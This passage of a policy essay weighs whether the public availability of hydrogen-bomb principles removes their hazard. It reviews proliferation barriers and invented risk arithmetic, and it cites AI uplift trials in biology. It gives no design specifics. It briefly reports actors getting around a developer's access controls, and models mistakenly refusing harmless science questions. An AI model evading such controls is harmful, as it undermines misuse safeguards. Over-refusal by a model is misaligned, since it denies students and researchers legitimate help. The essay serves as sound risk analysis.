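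The need for testing was another obstacle. The Livermore physicists saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without a test, and testing became politically harder. In 1963 or soon after, most countries signed a treaty banning tests in the open air. In 1996 the United Nations opened a treaty banning all nuclear explosions for signature, but it has never come into force. India tested in 1974 and not again until 1998. After India and Pakistan tested that year, North Korea was the only country known to have carried out a nuclear test over the next quarter century. A government unwilling to test could have learned everything in Morland's article and still lacked a hydrogen bomb it could trust.

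Demand for thermonuclear weapons was also weak. Wellerstein argues that the distinction between fission and fusion weapons came to seem almost irrelevant, because either kind was terrible enough. When India announced a thermonuclear test in 1998, other countries were alarmed that India and Pakistan were preparing for nuclear war, and few people cared which type of bomb was involved. A government that wants to deter its neighbours may decide that fission weapons are enough. South Africa went further and dismantled its small arsenal at the end of the Cold War.

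Each of these conditions would have produced the same quiet decade whether or not the published idea was useful. Publication may, however, have helped India and North Korea, which both claimed thermonuclear tests long after 1979, when their scientists could read what Morland and others had written. There is no public evidence that they relied on it, but their programmes are secret, so this is only weak evidence that they didn't.

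Counting nuclear powers is also a poor way to detect harm, because the count doesn't show whether leaked information helped a country get the bomb sooner. The Soviet Union had the physicists, industry and determination to build a fission bomb, and would almost certainly have built one without Fuchs. But his spying may have brought it forward by a year or two, at the start of the Cold War. If publication in 1979 saved some later programme a year, the list of thermonuclear powers would not show it.

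Fission weapons offer a better test of the public-availability argument, because a country can develop one without first building another kind of nuclear weapon. Dozens of countries had competent physicists in the decades after the Livermore team succeeded. Yet Kennedy's warning of 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s did not come true, and there are nine today. If a lack of design information had been the main obstacle, the number should have grown much faster. Treaties, inspections and American promises of protection also discouraged governments from trying, so the slow spread does not show that the information was useless to those who did try.

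## What does a hydrogen bomb require besides information?

A country that wants nuclear weapons needs enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, scientists and skilled engineers, computers, money, somewhere to build and test, and institutions that can manage a huge construction project. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), an article in the CIA's journal, calls this list incomplete, and the list covers only fission bombs. A government that already has fission weapons has most of these, while a terrorist group has almost none.

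### Fissile material

To make bomb material from mined uranium, a country has to enrich it, or turn some of it into plutonium in a reactor and then extract the plutonium. Either route takes large industrial plants and years of work. After running its wartime enrichment plants for a year, the United States had enough enriched uranium for one bomb, according to Dennis.

Later programmes struggled with the same step even though the science was public. In *Botching the Bomb*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans (2012) noted that Iran had taken 25 years to begin accumulating uranium that was still well short of weapons grade. Iran has since come much closer to weapons grade. Iraq spent ten years and a billion dollars in the 1980s without making any weapons-grade uranium.

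International inspection concentrates on this material because no one can build a bomb without it and inspectors can measure it, which they can't do with what physicists know. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. American programmes also review nuclear exports and research ways to detect secret production abroad, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*.

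Large plants can be hidden, however. Iraq hid most of its programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors were shocked to find many well-equipped secret sites. Hymans says inspectors started acting "less like tourists and more like detectives" only in the 1990s. South Africa's secret programme, by contrast, was smaller but well known to American intelligence.

Someone who cannot make fissile material might steal it or be given it. Police have seized stolen weapon-usable material several times since the early 1990s, though the confirmed cases involved too little for a bomb. News reports say that China gave Pakistan blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. Dennis thinks the gift hardly sped up Pakistan's program, because its scientists still had to learn how to build a weapon.

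Iraq also had a small stock of highly enriched reactor fuel, which France and Russia had supplied under inspection. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Saddam Hussein's government tried to turn this fuel into a single bomb within months. The attempt hit technical problems and made almost no progress, as Hymans recounts in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*. Fissile material is necessary, but a government with some of it and a large staff can still fail to build a bomb.

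### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his colleague Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could, in a qualified sense, be uninvented. They wrote that designers rely on tacit knowledge as well as textbook physics. The physics would survive, but if a generation of designers died without training successors, a later government would have to go through something like the original invention again. Their argument disputes the common claim that nuclear disarmament cannot last because nobody can uninvent the bomb.

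A country building its first bomb from public documents is in a similar position to one rebuilding its arsenal after a long gap, so the argument also applies to newcomers. MacKenzie and Spinardi summarised their evidence in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* They began with the wartime project, whose physicists expected the design work to be easy once they had the material. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to bother joining Los Alamos. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

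Even with the sketch, measurements and detailed description that Fuchs supplied, the Soviet Union took four years to copy an American bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain tried to copy the same bomb and also took longer than the Americans, even though some of its scientists had worked on the original. It ended up with a significantly different design.

These comparisons don't isolate tacit knowledge, because both countries also had to build a nuclear industry, and the Soviet Union did so while rebuilding after the Second World War. Some of the delay came from the difficulty of making plutonium, but nobody can say exactly how much.

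MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed weapon designers at Los Alamos and Livermore. The laboratories' simulation programs had grown to as many as a million lines, but the designers were emphatic that these did not replace human judgement. Only a few dozen Americans were fully experienced designers, and that number was falling as people retired. Dennis, drawing on this and similar research, estimates that it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapon designer. Laboratory managers have since made the same point about judgement, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*

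The designers knew the work better than anyone, but they had reason to stress how irreplaceable they were, because the laboratories needed to justify keeping their staff after testing ended. They were also describing refined warheads, in which a small change can matter a great deal. A crude bomb might need less judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that their research did not rule out people "prepared to take short cuts" putting together a crude device reasonably quickly, and said that South Africa had to some extent done so.

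Livermore's early history comes closer to a fair test of whether written information is enough. When the laboratory opened in 1952, its designers had access to all the written secrets of Los Alamos, but their first two test devices failed. One explosion was so weak that it left its tower standing. Dennis takes this as evidence that documents are not enough, though he notes that Livermore was deliberately trying designs unlike those of Los Alamos. A team that copied the Los Alamos designs might have succeeded.

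Tacit knowledge can also become less important as tools improve. Dennis's example is the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine that does it. Better tools have presumably also replaced some of the skills that bomb-makers needed in 1945. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" that causes early failures, higher costs and delay, but will not stop a determined state.

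A government can also try to hire skilled people. Iran appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist, according to Dennis. Hymans thinks such recruitment is less of a danger than people feared when the Soviet Union collapsed, because most Soviet experts preferred jobs in the West and dictators struggle to tell experts from frauds. President Juan Perón of Argentina put the Austrian physicist Ronald Richter in charge of his nuclear programme, announced in 1951 that Richter had achieved controlled fusion, and realised his mistake only after the claim was ridiculed abroad.

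### Fogbank

The United States has had trouble repeating its own work. In 2000 NNSA began refurbishing the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles, and needed a material code-named Fogbank, which American workers had last made in the 1980s. According to the GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who understood it had retired or left. The only original facility left was a small pilot plant.

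NNSA recognised the danger at the start. It planned to build a new plant early enough to allow two years for relearning the process, to practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and to develop a substitute for Fogbank. But the new plant opened about a year late, and NNSA moved money away from the pilot plant, which stopped work there for a time. It also dropped the substitute, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again, although an earlier NNSA review had warned against that assumption.

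In March 2007 NNSA found problems with its final batches. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. The GAO put the extra cost at $69 million:

- $22 million to solve the production problems
- $23 million to develop a substitute after all
- $24 million to keep the assembly plant and its technicians ready while they waited

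Some journalists took the episode as proof that American expertise was eroding. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objected that the audit showed terrible management, not a lack of expertise. The GAO's account partly supports the Center, since the plant's late opening matched the warhead's delay almost exactly. But NNSA needed two years for relearning only because it had lost the knowledge, and good management would have hidden that loss without preventing it.

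Fogbank is strong evidence that a state can forget how to make something, but it gives little reason to think that forgetting stops the state for long. NNSA had money, national laboratories and a pilot plant, and it recovered within a year of its deadline. A newcomer would have fewer resources but might not have to reproduce an exact material for an existing warhead.

Keeping skills is still a problem. In July 2026, the GAO reported in *National Nuclear Security Administration* that NNSA had begun but not completed a study of the scientific and technical workforce it would need.

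### Why well-funded programmes fail

Hymans counts seventeen countries that made a firm political decision to build nuclear weapons. All seven that started before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea succeeded, taking about seventeen years on average. Six failed, and the outcome of Iran's programme was undecided when he wrote.

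With so few cases, this could be luck. Leave Iran out, so that there are ten successes and six failures. If the date a project started had nothing to do with its outcome, the probability that all six failures would fall among the nine later projects is:

(number of ways to choose 6 of the 9 later projects) ÷ (number of ways to choose 6 of all 16) = 84 ÷ 8,008 ≈ 1 per cent

So chance is an unlikely explanation, but the calculation can't identify the real one. Hymans blames bad management. A weapon programme needs many highly trained people to cooperate and to report problems honestly, which they are more likely to do if their superiors respect their professional judgement. In a state where a ruler's whims override officials and rules, leaders interfere in technical decisions, especially when they badly want the bomb, and employees learn to hide mistakes.

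Iraq is his main example. In 1987 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, asked Mahdi Obeidi how long his team would need to get an enrichment machine running. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and an expensive part cracked on its first run. Libya bought everything the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had to sell, and inspectors later found much of it still in its packing crates.

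China was poorer than either country but tested a bomb in 1964, three years ahead of its target. Hymans gives much of the credit to General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and protected its experts from politics. "As a manager, I am a servant," Nie liked to say. If the project had finished on schedule, it would have run into the Cultural Revolution, when the authorities sent leading nuclear scientists to work on pig farms.

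Other scholars in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) admired *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the book in which Hymans set out this theory, but questioned how much management explains. Matthew Fuhrmann pointed out that the Soviet Union and China succeeded quickly under the kind of ruler who, according to the theory, should have ruined their programmes. He also thought Hymans dismissed rival explanations too soon, such as how badly a government wanted the bomb. America's speed, for example, is hard to explain without the Second World War.

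Gaurav Kampani argued that Saddam had left his nuclear scientists largely alone until 1987, yet they had made little progress. Iraq had too few technical staff and weak industry, which would have held back even a well-managed programme. Kampani also asked why the same regime had succeeded with missiles and chemical weapons if its management was so destructive. One possible answer is that those projects were easier, and that bad management does more harm on harder projects.

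The mix of countries trying to build a bomb also changed. By 1970, many of those best able to build one had already done so or had chosen to rely on American protection. Michael Chase, another reviewer, noted that under Hymans's theory, the countries most likely to succeed in future would be well-run American allies such as Japan and South Korea. The low success rate since 1970 reflects only the countries that tried, so it would be a poor forecast for a country like Japan.

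### Testing

A government that has built a weapon still has to find out whether it works. American intelligence agencies believed North Korea had one or two nuclear weapons by the 1990s, but its first test, in 2006, largely failed. Hymans says the second, in 2009, did not work properly either. Later tests produced much larger explosions.

Some states have relied on fission weapons they had not tested. Hymans counts Israel and Pakistan as having had usable weapons without a test, although Pakistan tested later. There is no comparable public evidence that any country has relied on a thermonuclear weapon without a full test, and the Livermore physicists of the 1960s thought it was impossible to design a credible one without testing.

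Better simulation may have weakened that objection, but Dennis reports that 10 to 30 per cent of American nuclear tests, or roughly 100 to 300 explosions, served to check the computer programs rather than a particular weapon. A newcomer would need its own tests, and each would reveal its work to the world. Monitoring stations around the world recorded all six of North Korea's tests.

### Money, time and the risk of discovery

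Building nuclear weapons takes money, but money does not explain why some countries succeed and others fail. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, once said that anyone with a hundred million dollars could become a nuclear power, but Iraq spent ten times that and failed. Hymans also found that the countries that failed had a higher average income per person when they started than those that succeeded.

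American spending shows roughly what a large, modern arsenal costs. NNSA requested $32.8 billion for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*. The GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) found that overruns on NNSA's major construction projects had grown from $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion since 2023, so even the most experienced nuclear state can't reliably predict what its plants will cost. But these figures are a poor guide to the minimum cost of a hydrogen bomb, since China built one during a decade of famine and upheaval.

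A slow programme is also easier to discover. Suppose that foreign intelligence services have a constant 10 per cent chance of uncovering a secret programme in any year. The chance that it stays hidden for n years is then:

0.9ⁿ

That gives a programme about a 48 per cent chance of staying undetected for seven years, the average for successful early projects, and about 17 per cent for seventeen years, the average for later ones. The 10 per cent yearly chance of detection is invented, and the real chance would rise as the plants grew. But at any plausible rate a longer programme is more likely to be detected, so anything that shortened it would also make it harder to catch.

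Discovering a weapons programme does not guarantee that anyone will stop it. Other governments knew about Pakistan's and North Korea's efforts for years without stopping them. Military attacks can backfire. Hymans argues that Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 turned Saddam's vague interest into a firm commitment and rallied his scientists behind it. Intelligence agencies can also overestimate how close a country is to a bomb. In the 1990s, most official American and Israeli estimates were that Iran would have the bomb by 2000, and officials later moved the date to 2005, then 2010, then 2015.

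### Who could realistically build what?

| Barrier | State with fission weapons | State without them | Non-state group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Has a supply | Must build plants, divert civilian material or find a donor | Must steal it or find a donor |
| Tacit knowledge | Has experienced fission designers, but must learn the thermonuclear step | Must learn or hire almost all of it | Must recruit people who already have it |
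| Organisation | Has already run one successful programme | Depends on its institutions; most attempts since 1970 failed | Cannot run an industrial programme |
| Testing | Possible, but politically costly | May do without it for a fission weapon, not for a credible hydrogen bomb | No practical way to test |
| Money and time | Considerable, but much of the industry exists | Probably billions of dollars and a decade or more | Far too little for production plants |
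| Discovery | Others already know or suspect that it is armed, but would notice a test | Years of exposure to inspectors and spies | Theft or recruitment could alert the police |

A state with fission weapons can realistically aim for a hydrogen bomb. The five established thermonuclear powers all developed one within nine years of their first fission test, and India and North Korea have since claimed to have one too. The main remaining barriers are testing and the willingness to accept its expense and political consequences. Such a state could also benefit most from good information about the thermonuclear step, as France did from a foreign tip.

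Adding Hymans's averages to the intervals between first fission and first thermonuclear tests suggests that a state without nuclear weapons would take roughly ten to twenty-five years to develop both kinds of weapon. A country with strong institutions and advanced industry might be faster, and a badly run one would probably never finish. Most of these states could realistically aim only for a fission weapon, with a hydrogen bomb a distant prospect at best.

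A hydrogen bomb is not a realistic aim for a non-state group. It would need a reliable primary and a second device that no newcomer is known to have got working without tests, and the group could not carry out tests. A crude fission device is harder to rule out. Hymans argues that because whole states find the bomb so difficult, we should be very sceptical that terrorists could easily make one. But many of those states failed at producing the material, and a group that stole enough of it would skip that step. The group might also accept a device too unreliable and clumsy for any army. The strongest evidence against its chances is that Iraq's government, which already had enriched uranium, tried to make a single bomb quickly in 1990 and 1991 and failed.

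## Does public availability defeat the information-hazard argument?

Spreading information about nuclear weapon design may be harmful even though information alone has never produced a weapon. The argument that repeating public information does no harm depends on an unstated premise, that everyone who might misuse the information already has it or could get it with almost no effort. But information is public if it is openly available somewhere, however few people know it. A report in a university library is public even if only three people have read it and only one of them understood it.

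Bostrom calls it a mistake to suppose that an idea in the public domain can do no further harm. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) give public availability more weight in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, judging how hazardous information is by how much capacity for harm it adds to what is already widely available. By that test, repeating a well-known fact adds nothing, but clearly explaining an obscure paper might.

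### How information travels

Bostrom sorts hazards partly by the form in which information travels, and public availability matters much more to some forms than to others.

A data hazard comes from specifics such as a blueprint. Detailed specifications for thermonuclear weapons are still secret, so the public-availability argument doesn't apply to them. It applies best to an idea hazard, where a general idea is dangerous because some people can work out the details themselves. In the early 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union both had such people looking for a way to build a hydrogen bomb. Their counterparts in any government today have presumably read the general principle already, so repeating it would teach them nothing new.

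An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already known, so publication doesn't remove it. It matters most when an attacker has overlooked the option. Lewis and colleagues give two cases: American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme, and the 1925 Geneva ban on using such weapons suggested to Japan that Western powers thought them useful. Dictators already know about the hydrogen bomb, but someone can still draw their attention to a neglected paper or a particular method, and clumsy concealment can do the same. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices someone hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. An AI model that discussed nine topics freely and refused the tenth would give the same kind of clue.

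A template hazard comes from an example that others can imitate, such as the way an organisation works. Bostrom doesn't apply the term to weapon programmes, but if Hymans is right that good management decides whether they succeed, published histories of well-run programmes are templates. No government treats these histories as secrets. They are also hard to use, because reading about General Nie won't stop a ruler's engineers from being afraid of him.

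### What repetition can add

Repeating public information can make it easier to find. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, an article about biotechnology, describes a tragedy of the commons in which each citation of a public hazard seems nearly harmless, but together the citations put dangerous details within everyone's reach. An AI model can make the information even easier to find, because the user doesn't have to know which documents to look for.

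How much a model's help with finding information matters depends on what else the project requires. Suppose a model spares a government the two years that Morland spent on his research, but the government needs ten years to make fissile material. Its physicists could do that research while the plants are being built, so the government would not get a bomb any sooner with the model. The help makes a difference when finding information is the slowest part of the work, or when people would otherwise give up early on.

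Aggregation was the government's theory in 1979, when it argued that public concepts could become secret once someone put them together. Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows why aggregation can matter. Suppose a task needs ten pieces of information, all of them public, and a searcher has an 80 per cent chance of finding and recognising each one. The chance of getting all ten is:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11 per cent

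If a good compiler raises the chance for each piece to 95 per cent, the result is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 per cent

No single improvement looks alarming, yet the complete set has become more than five times as likely.

The reply is that compiling the public pieces adds less danger when another piece is secret. If the searcher has only a 1 per cent chance of working out the tenth piece, the chance of getting the whole set can't exceed 1 per cent, however well someone compiles the other nine. Lewis and colleagues similarly argue that a "piece of the puzzle" is less hazardous the more of the other pieces remain unknown, and that the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous. For thermonuclear weapons, the hardest pieces probably include the specifications and test data, which governments still hold. This is a good reply for now, but it would weaken as more pieces came out. Defenders can add that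 every textbook and encyclopedia aggregates information, so aggregation can't be a sufficient reason to restrict something.

A third mechanism is that AI can explain material to people who could not have followed the original. The evidence for this comes from biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the ordinary internet, on questions and computer tasks that included expert-level virology. The internet-only group got about 5 per cent right, and the group with AI got over 17 per cent. Public availability evidently had not given novices what the models did, although those with AI still got most answers wrong.

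Whether such explanations are dangerous depends on who receives them. Lewis and colleagues point out that if the likely adversaries are few and sophisticated, sharing an easily discovered fact does little harm, because they know it already or soon will. If the adversaries are many and unsophisticated, sharing it may give most of them something they could not have found alone. The same article contains the best reply for nuclear weapons, that even perfect knowledge makes them feasible only for large, state-like actors. Most such actors employ physicists who don't need the explanation, and the people who need it most can't build the weapon. The exception is a government with money and perhaps material but too few competent staff, such as Iraq's in the 1980s.

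Finally, repeating a public claim can confirm it, which would be very valuable to someone who has to choose between incompatible accounts of a weapon. A model trained only on public text can't provide trustworthy confirmation, because it can't check the accounts any better than other outsiders can. Its answers would be authoritative only if its developer had trained it on secret data or had corrected them with help from people who know the secrets.

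### Multiplying the steps

These replies lean heavily on the idea that a would-be builder lacks other things besides information. A simple model shows how much work that idea can do. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, express the risk of deliberate misuse as:

expected harm = N × P × H

N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and H is the harm a success would do. When an attacker must complete several steps, P is the product of each step's probability of success, given that the steps before it succeeded.

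For a group that wants a crude nuclear weapon, a rough version has four steps:

P = design knowledge × material × fabrication × escaping detection

All the numbers in the table are invented to show how the arithmetic works. They are not estimates.

| Case | Design knowledge | Material | Fabrication | Escaping detection | Chance of success | Compared with start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.000012 | 1 |
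| Perfect design knowledge | 1 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.00002 | 1.67 |
| Fabrication three times as likely | 0.6 | 0.002 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.000036 | 3 |
| Both improvements | 1 | 0.002 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.00006 | 5 |

The design-knowledge term starts at 0.6 and cannot exceed 1, so perfect design knowledge can raise the total by at most two thirds. Public availability is a reason to start the term that high. The public-availability argument is right that the more a group can already learn from books, the less a better explanation can add.

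The scarcity of material, by contrast, keeps the absolute gain small but does not change the relative gain. With the material term at 0.002, perfect design knowledge adds 8 successes per million attempts. If material were a hundred times easier to get, at 0.2, the same improvement would add 800 per million, and the relative gain would still be two thirds. A newspaper could truthfully report the first case as "AI raises the chance of a terrorist bomb by 67 per cent" or as "AI adds less than one chance in 100,000". People who quote only one of these figures can misunderstand each other.

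Tripling the fabrication term triples the total, which is more than perfect design knowledge can do. The model therefore largely supports the public-availability argument if AI only repeats facts, but if AI also coaches people through practical problems, it doesn't matter that the physics is public. Improvements to separate steps can also combine. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which concerns an AI model for biology, reports a 2020 mathematical result by Sandberg and Nelson. Under certain assumptions about how attackers and attacks are distributed, making several steps easier effectively shortens the whole chain.

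A plain product can also mislead by hiding alternatives. Anterola and colleagues point out that when an attacker can complete a step by either of two routes, with probabilities a and b, the chance of completing it is:

1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b)

If a group has a 0.001 chance of stealing fissile material and an independent 0.001 chance of receiving it as a gift, its overall chance of getting the material is about 0.002, the figure in the table. Counting only theft would underestimate the risk by about half.

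### More attempts

The table covers one attempt. Expected harm also depends on how many people try, which analysts of nuclear terrorism have long had to guess. BASIC's *The P[b(j)] of Proliferation*, a commentary from a British security think tank, lists some inputs to a 2006 model by the Harvard researcher Matthew Bunn. He supposed two plausible nuclear terrorist groups, each with a 0.3 chance of trying to acquire a weapon or material in a given year, which makes 0.6 attempts a year. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2007) reports that Bunn's calculation put the annual risk of nuclear terrorism at just over 3 per cent. The blog favours a figure about ten times lower, because fissile material is so hard to get. Over a decade, the chance of an attack is 29 per cent in Bunn's numerical example and about 3 per cent with the lower figure. Two informed people could disagree that much without disputing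 anything about weapon design, and the model helps show which assumption they disagree on.

AI could increase the number of attempts even if it taught nobody anything new. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) argues that in hacking, help with strategy and planning may increase the number of people able to attempt an attack, or the number of attempts each can make. In the invented nuclear example, ten attempts at the starting probability give 0.00012 expected successes. Twenty attempts with perfect design knowledge give 0.0004, more than three times as many, even though each attempt is only two thirds more likely to succeed.

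That comparison assumes that the extra people are as able as the first ten, which is doubtful. If a chatbot prompts ten newcomers to try, and their chance of fabricating the weapon is 0.01 instead of 0.1, they add only 0.00002 expected successes in total. Their failures might also do harm or lead the police to them. A model that explained honestly how hard the work is could also put some people off. A chatbot could therefore raise or lower N, but someone who looks only at the chance of success per attempt will miss that effect.

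### Where the argument holds

The "already public" argument is sound when the people who could misuse the information already have it in a usable form, or when they lack something else so badly that the information hardly matters. It fails when the information is scattered or hard to understand, many people would like to misuse it, and the remaining steps are easy.

For the general principle of the hydrogen bomb, the argument that public availability removes the hazard holds for established nuclear states, which know far more than the public does, and for terrorist groups, which have nothing to apply the principle to. The argument is weaker for a government that has fission weapons, or soon will, but is short of good physicists. Such a government would have the material to make use of a clear explanation. It would benefit mostly from the explanation and from help with the calculations, since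 the principle itself takes a minute to read.

A judgement of this kind can also become outdated. Lewis and colleagues note that information can become more hazardous when a technique it depends on gets cheaper. The published physics of fission would be more dangerous if enriching uranium were easy, even if nothing more were published.

### Why biology is different

Materials are easier to obtain for a biological weapon than for a nuclear one. Enriched uranium has to be produced in an industrial plant, whereas pathogens occur in nature and multiply by themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that the genetic sequences of several lethal pathogens are public, and that the price of making DNA to order fell from about $10 per base pair, the basic unit of a sequence, in 2000 to less than 10 cents. Companies can still screen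 orders for DNA, but much of that screening is voluntary. In the model, the material step is therefore far more likely to succeed than it is for a nuclear weapon, so the same improvement in knowledge raises the overall chance of success by far more in absolute terms.

The concern is also almost entirely about public knowledge. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) found no credible claims that AI models were suggesting previously unknown ways to make biological weapons, and located the danger in making known ways more accessible. The writer Holden Karnofsky, whose reasoning *Dark Speculation* (2025) summarises, thinks the world has been relying not on secrecy but on the fact that few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one. If he is right, public information can still become more dangerous, because AI could give people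 who want to use such a weapon the skills to make it.

The best experiment so far gives mixed evidence on whether AI helps novices more than the internet alone. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that modelled the production of a virus. Half, chosen at random, had only the internet. The others also had the leading AI models of the time, without the usual misuse filters. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group, a difference well within chance. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model.

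This result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Because the participants received a working laboratory and its supplies, the trial tested roughly the fabrication term of the model and not the material term.

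People who have studied the trial disagree about why the models helped so little. If the obstacle was tacit knowledge, better models might not help much more. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, including on steps that needed no manual skill. Models released in 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. This removes one reason to expect the old result to last, though it doesn't prove that a new trial would find a larger effect.

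The same organisation, SecureBio, which works on preventing biological attacks, disputes more generally how much protection inexperience offers. Its paper *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) distinguishes expert judgement, which takes years to acquire, from basic laboratory skills, which people pick up in weeks and which American universities teach to more than 100,000 biology graduates a year. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive in culture, far more than the researchers had expected, though very few in either group completed the whole sequence. The contrast with nuclear weapons is still large. Dennis estimated that it would take ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapon designer.

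There is little evidence from actual misuse. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the developer Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons. Anthropic did not take these cases as a sign that its models were bringing an attack closer, but it did see evidence that researchers linked to "state actors of concern" were routinely getting around its access controls. It acknowledged that intent is hard to determine. Bettelheim and Owens also cite a survey of more than 100 national security experts, in which 70 per cent thought that AI already raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will within two to three years. The survey measures expert opinion, which may not match the actual risk. Herzog and colleagues note that several leading developers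 have added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons.

Nobody can put reliable numbers into the model for biology either. Anterola and colleagues regard every probability in it as a structured expert guess, because sophisticated biological attacks are too rare to check the guesses against. They accept that physical and practical obstacles still hold back an attacker who has all the information, but describe this as an assumption that needs monitoring, since automated laboratories and design software are reducing those obstacles. For nuclear weapons, the evidence for a similar claim is that governments have struggled to produce fissile material for eighty years. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the nuclear record as reassurance about biology, or the risks in biology as a reason for alarm about the hydrogen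 bomb.

### The price of keeping quiet

Restricting information has drawbacks even when the hazard is real, and some of them reduce safety. In 2013 researchers reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence to prevent misuse, which limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. Lewis and colleagues recount that when other laboratories did get samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. Secrecy had helped to delay the correction of an alarming mistake.

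Publishing dangerous biological research has sometimes helped defenders. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice, raising fears that someone could modify smallpox in the same way. Critics thought the paper should not have been published, while others credited it with showing that vaccines might not be enough and prompting work on drugs against smallpox. Biological information often helps defenders as well as attackers, so withholding it can lead to deaths. Nuclear design information helps defenders much less, because there is no equivalent of a vaccine against a hydrogen bomb. It is useful mostly for energy research, history and public debate.

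The benefits of openness still count. Knoll wanted to publish Morland's article because officials were using secrecy to avoid questions about plutonium and warhead storage. Bostrom, who takes information hazards more seriously than most, also warns that restrictions have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that for many insiders "access to classified information is the chief source of their power". Kantrowitz also thought that openness in peacetime would make a country militarily stronger. Bostrom also describes what he calls a norm hazard, in which each convenient exception to truthful reporting may weaken a habit that a society would find hard to rebuild.

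AI restrictions have similar drawbacks. In *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, Richter (2026) asked four leading models 73 harmless science and technology questions and found that one apparently refused some by mistake. The Federation of American Scientists describes this as a trade-off developers often face, since blocking harmful answers can also block harmless ones. Mistaken refusals mostly affect students and researchers, because they ask most of the questions.

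To weigh these costs, one has to ask how much harm a restriction would prevent. The model gives a rough answer:

harm prevented = N × (increase in P) × H × (1 − a)

The new term, a, is the chance that the person would get equally good help elsewhere. Suppose there are ten attempts, the 0.000008 increase from perfect design knowledge, and a weapon that would kill 100,000 people. If nobody else offered the help, withholding it would prevent 8 expected deaths. If people could find it elsewhere 95 per cent of the time, withholding it would prevent 0.4. These numbers are invented too, but they illustrate how public availability reduces what a restriction can achieve, by an amount that depends on the kind of help.

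For a plain fact in print, a is close to 1. For patient tutoring or checking someone's calculations, it may be much lower, at least until other developers or open-weight models offer the same service. Lewis and colleagues favour intermediate measures for such cases, such as verifying who is asking, over a choice between full openness and silence. Refusing to tell a student what a secondary is leaves the public slightly less informed and prevents nothing, since the Department of Defense explains it in a handbook. But the public loses very little when a model won't check a stranger's weapon calculations, and the stranger may have no other way to get them checked.

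## How can an AI model's nuclear knowledge be tested when the answers are secret?

A company can ask its AI model hard questions about nuclear weapons, but its staff can check the replies only against public material, much of which is unconfirmed and contradictory.

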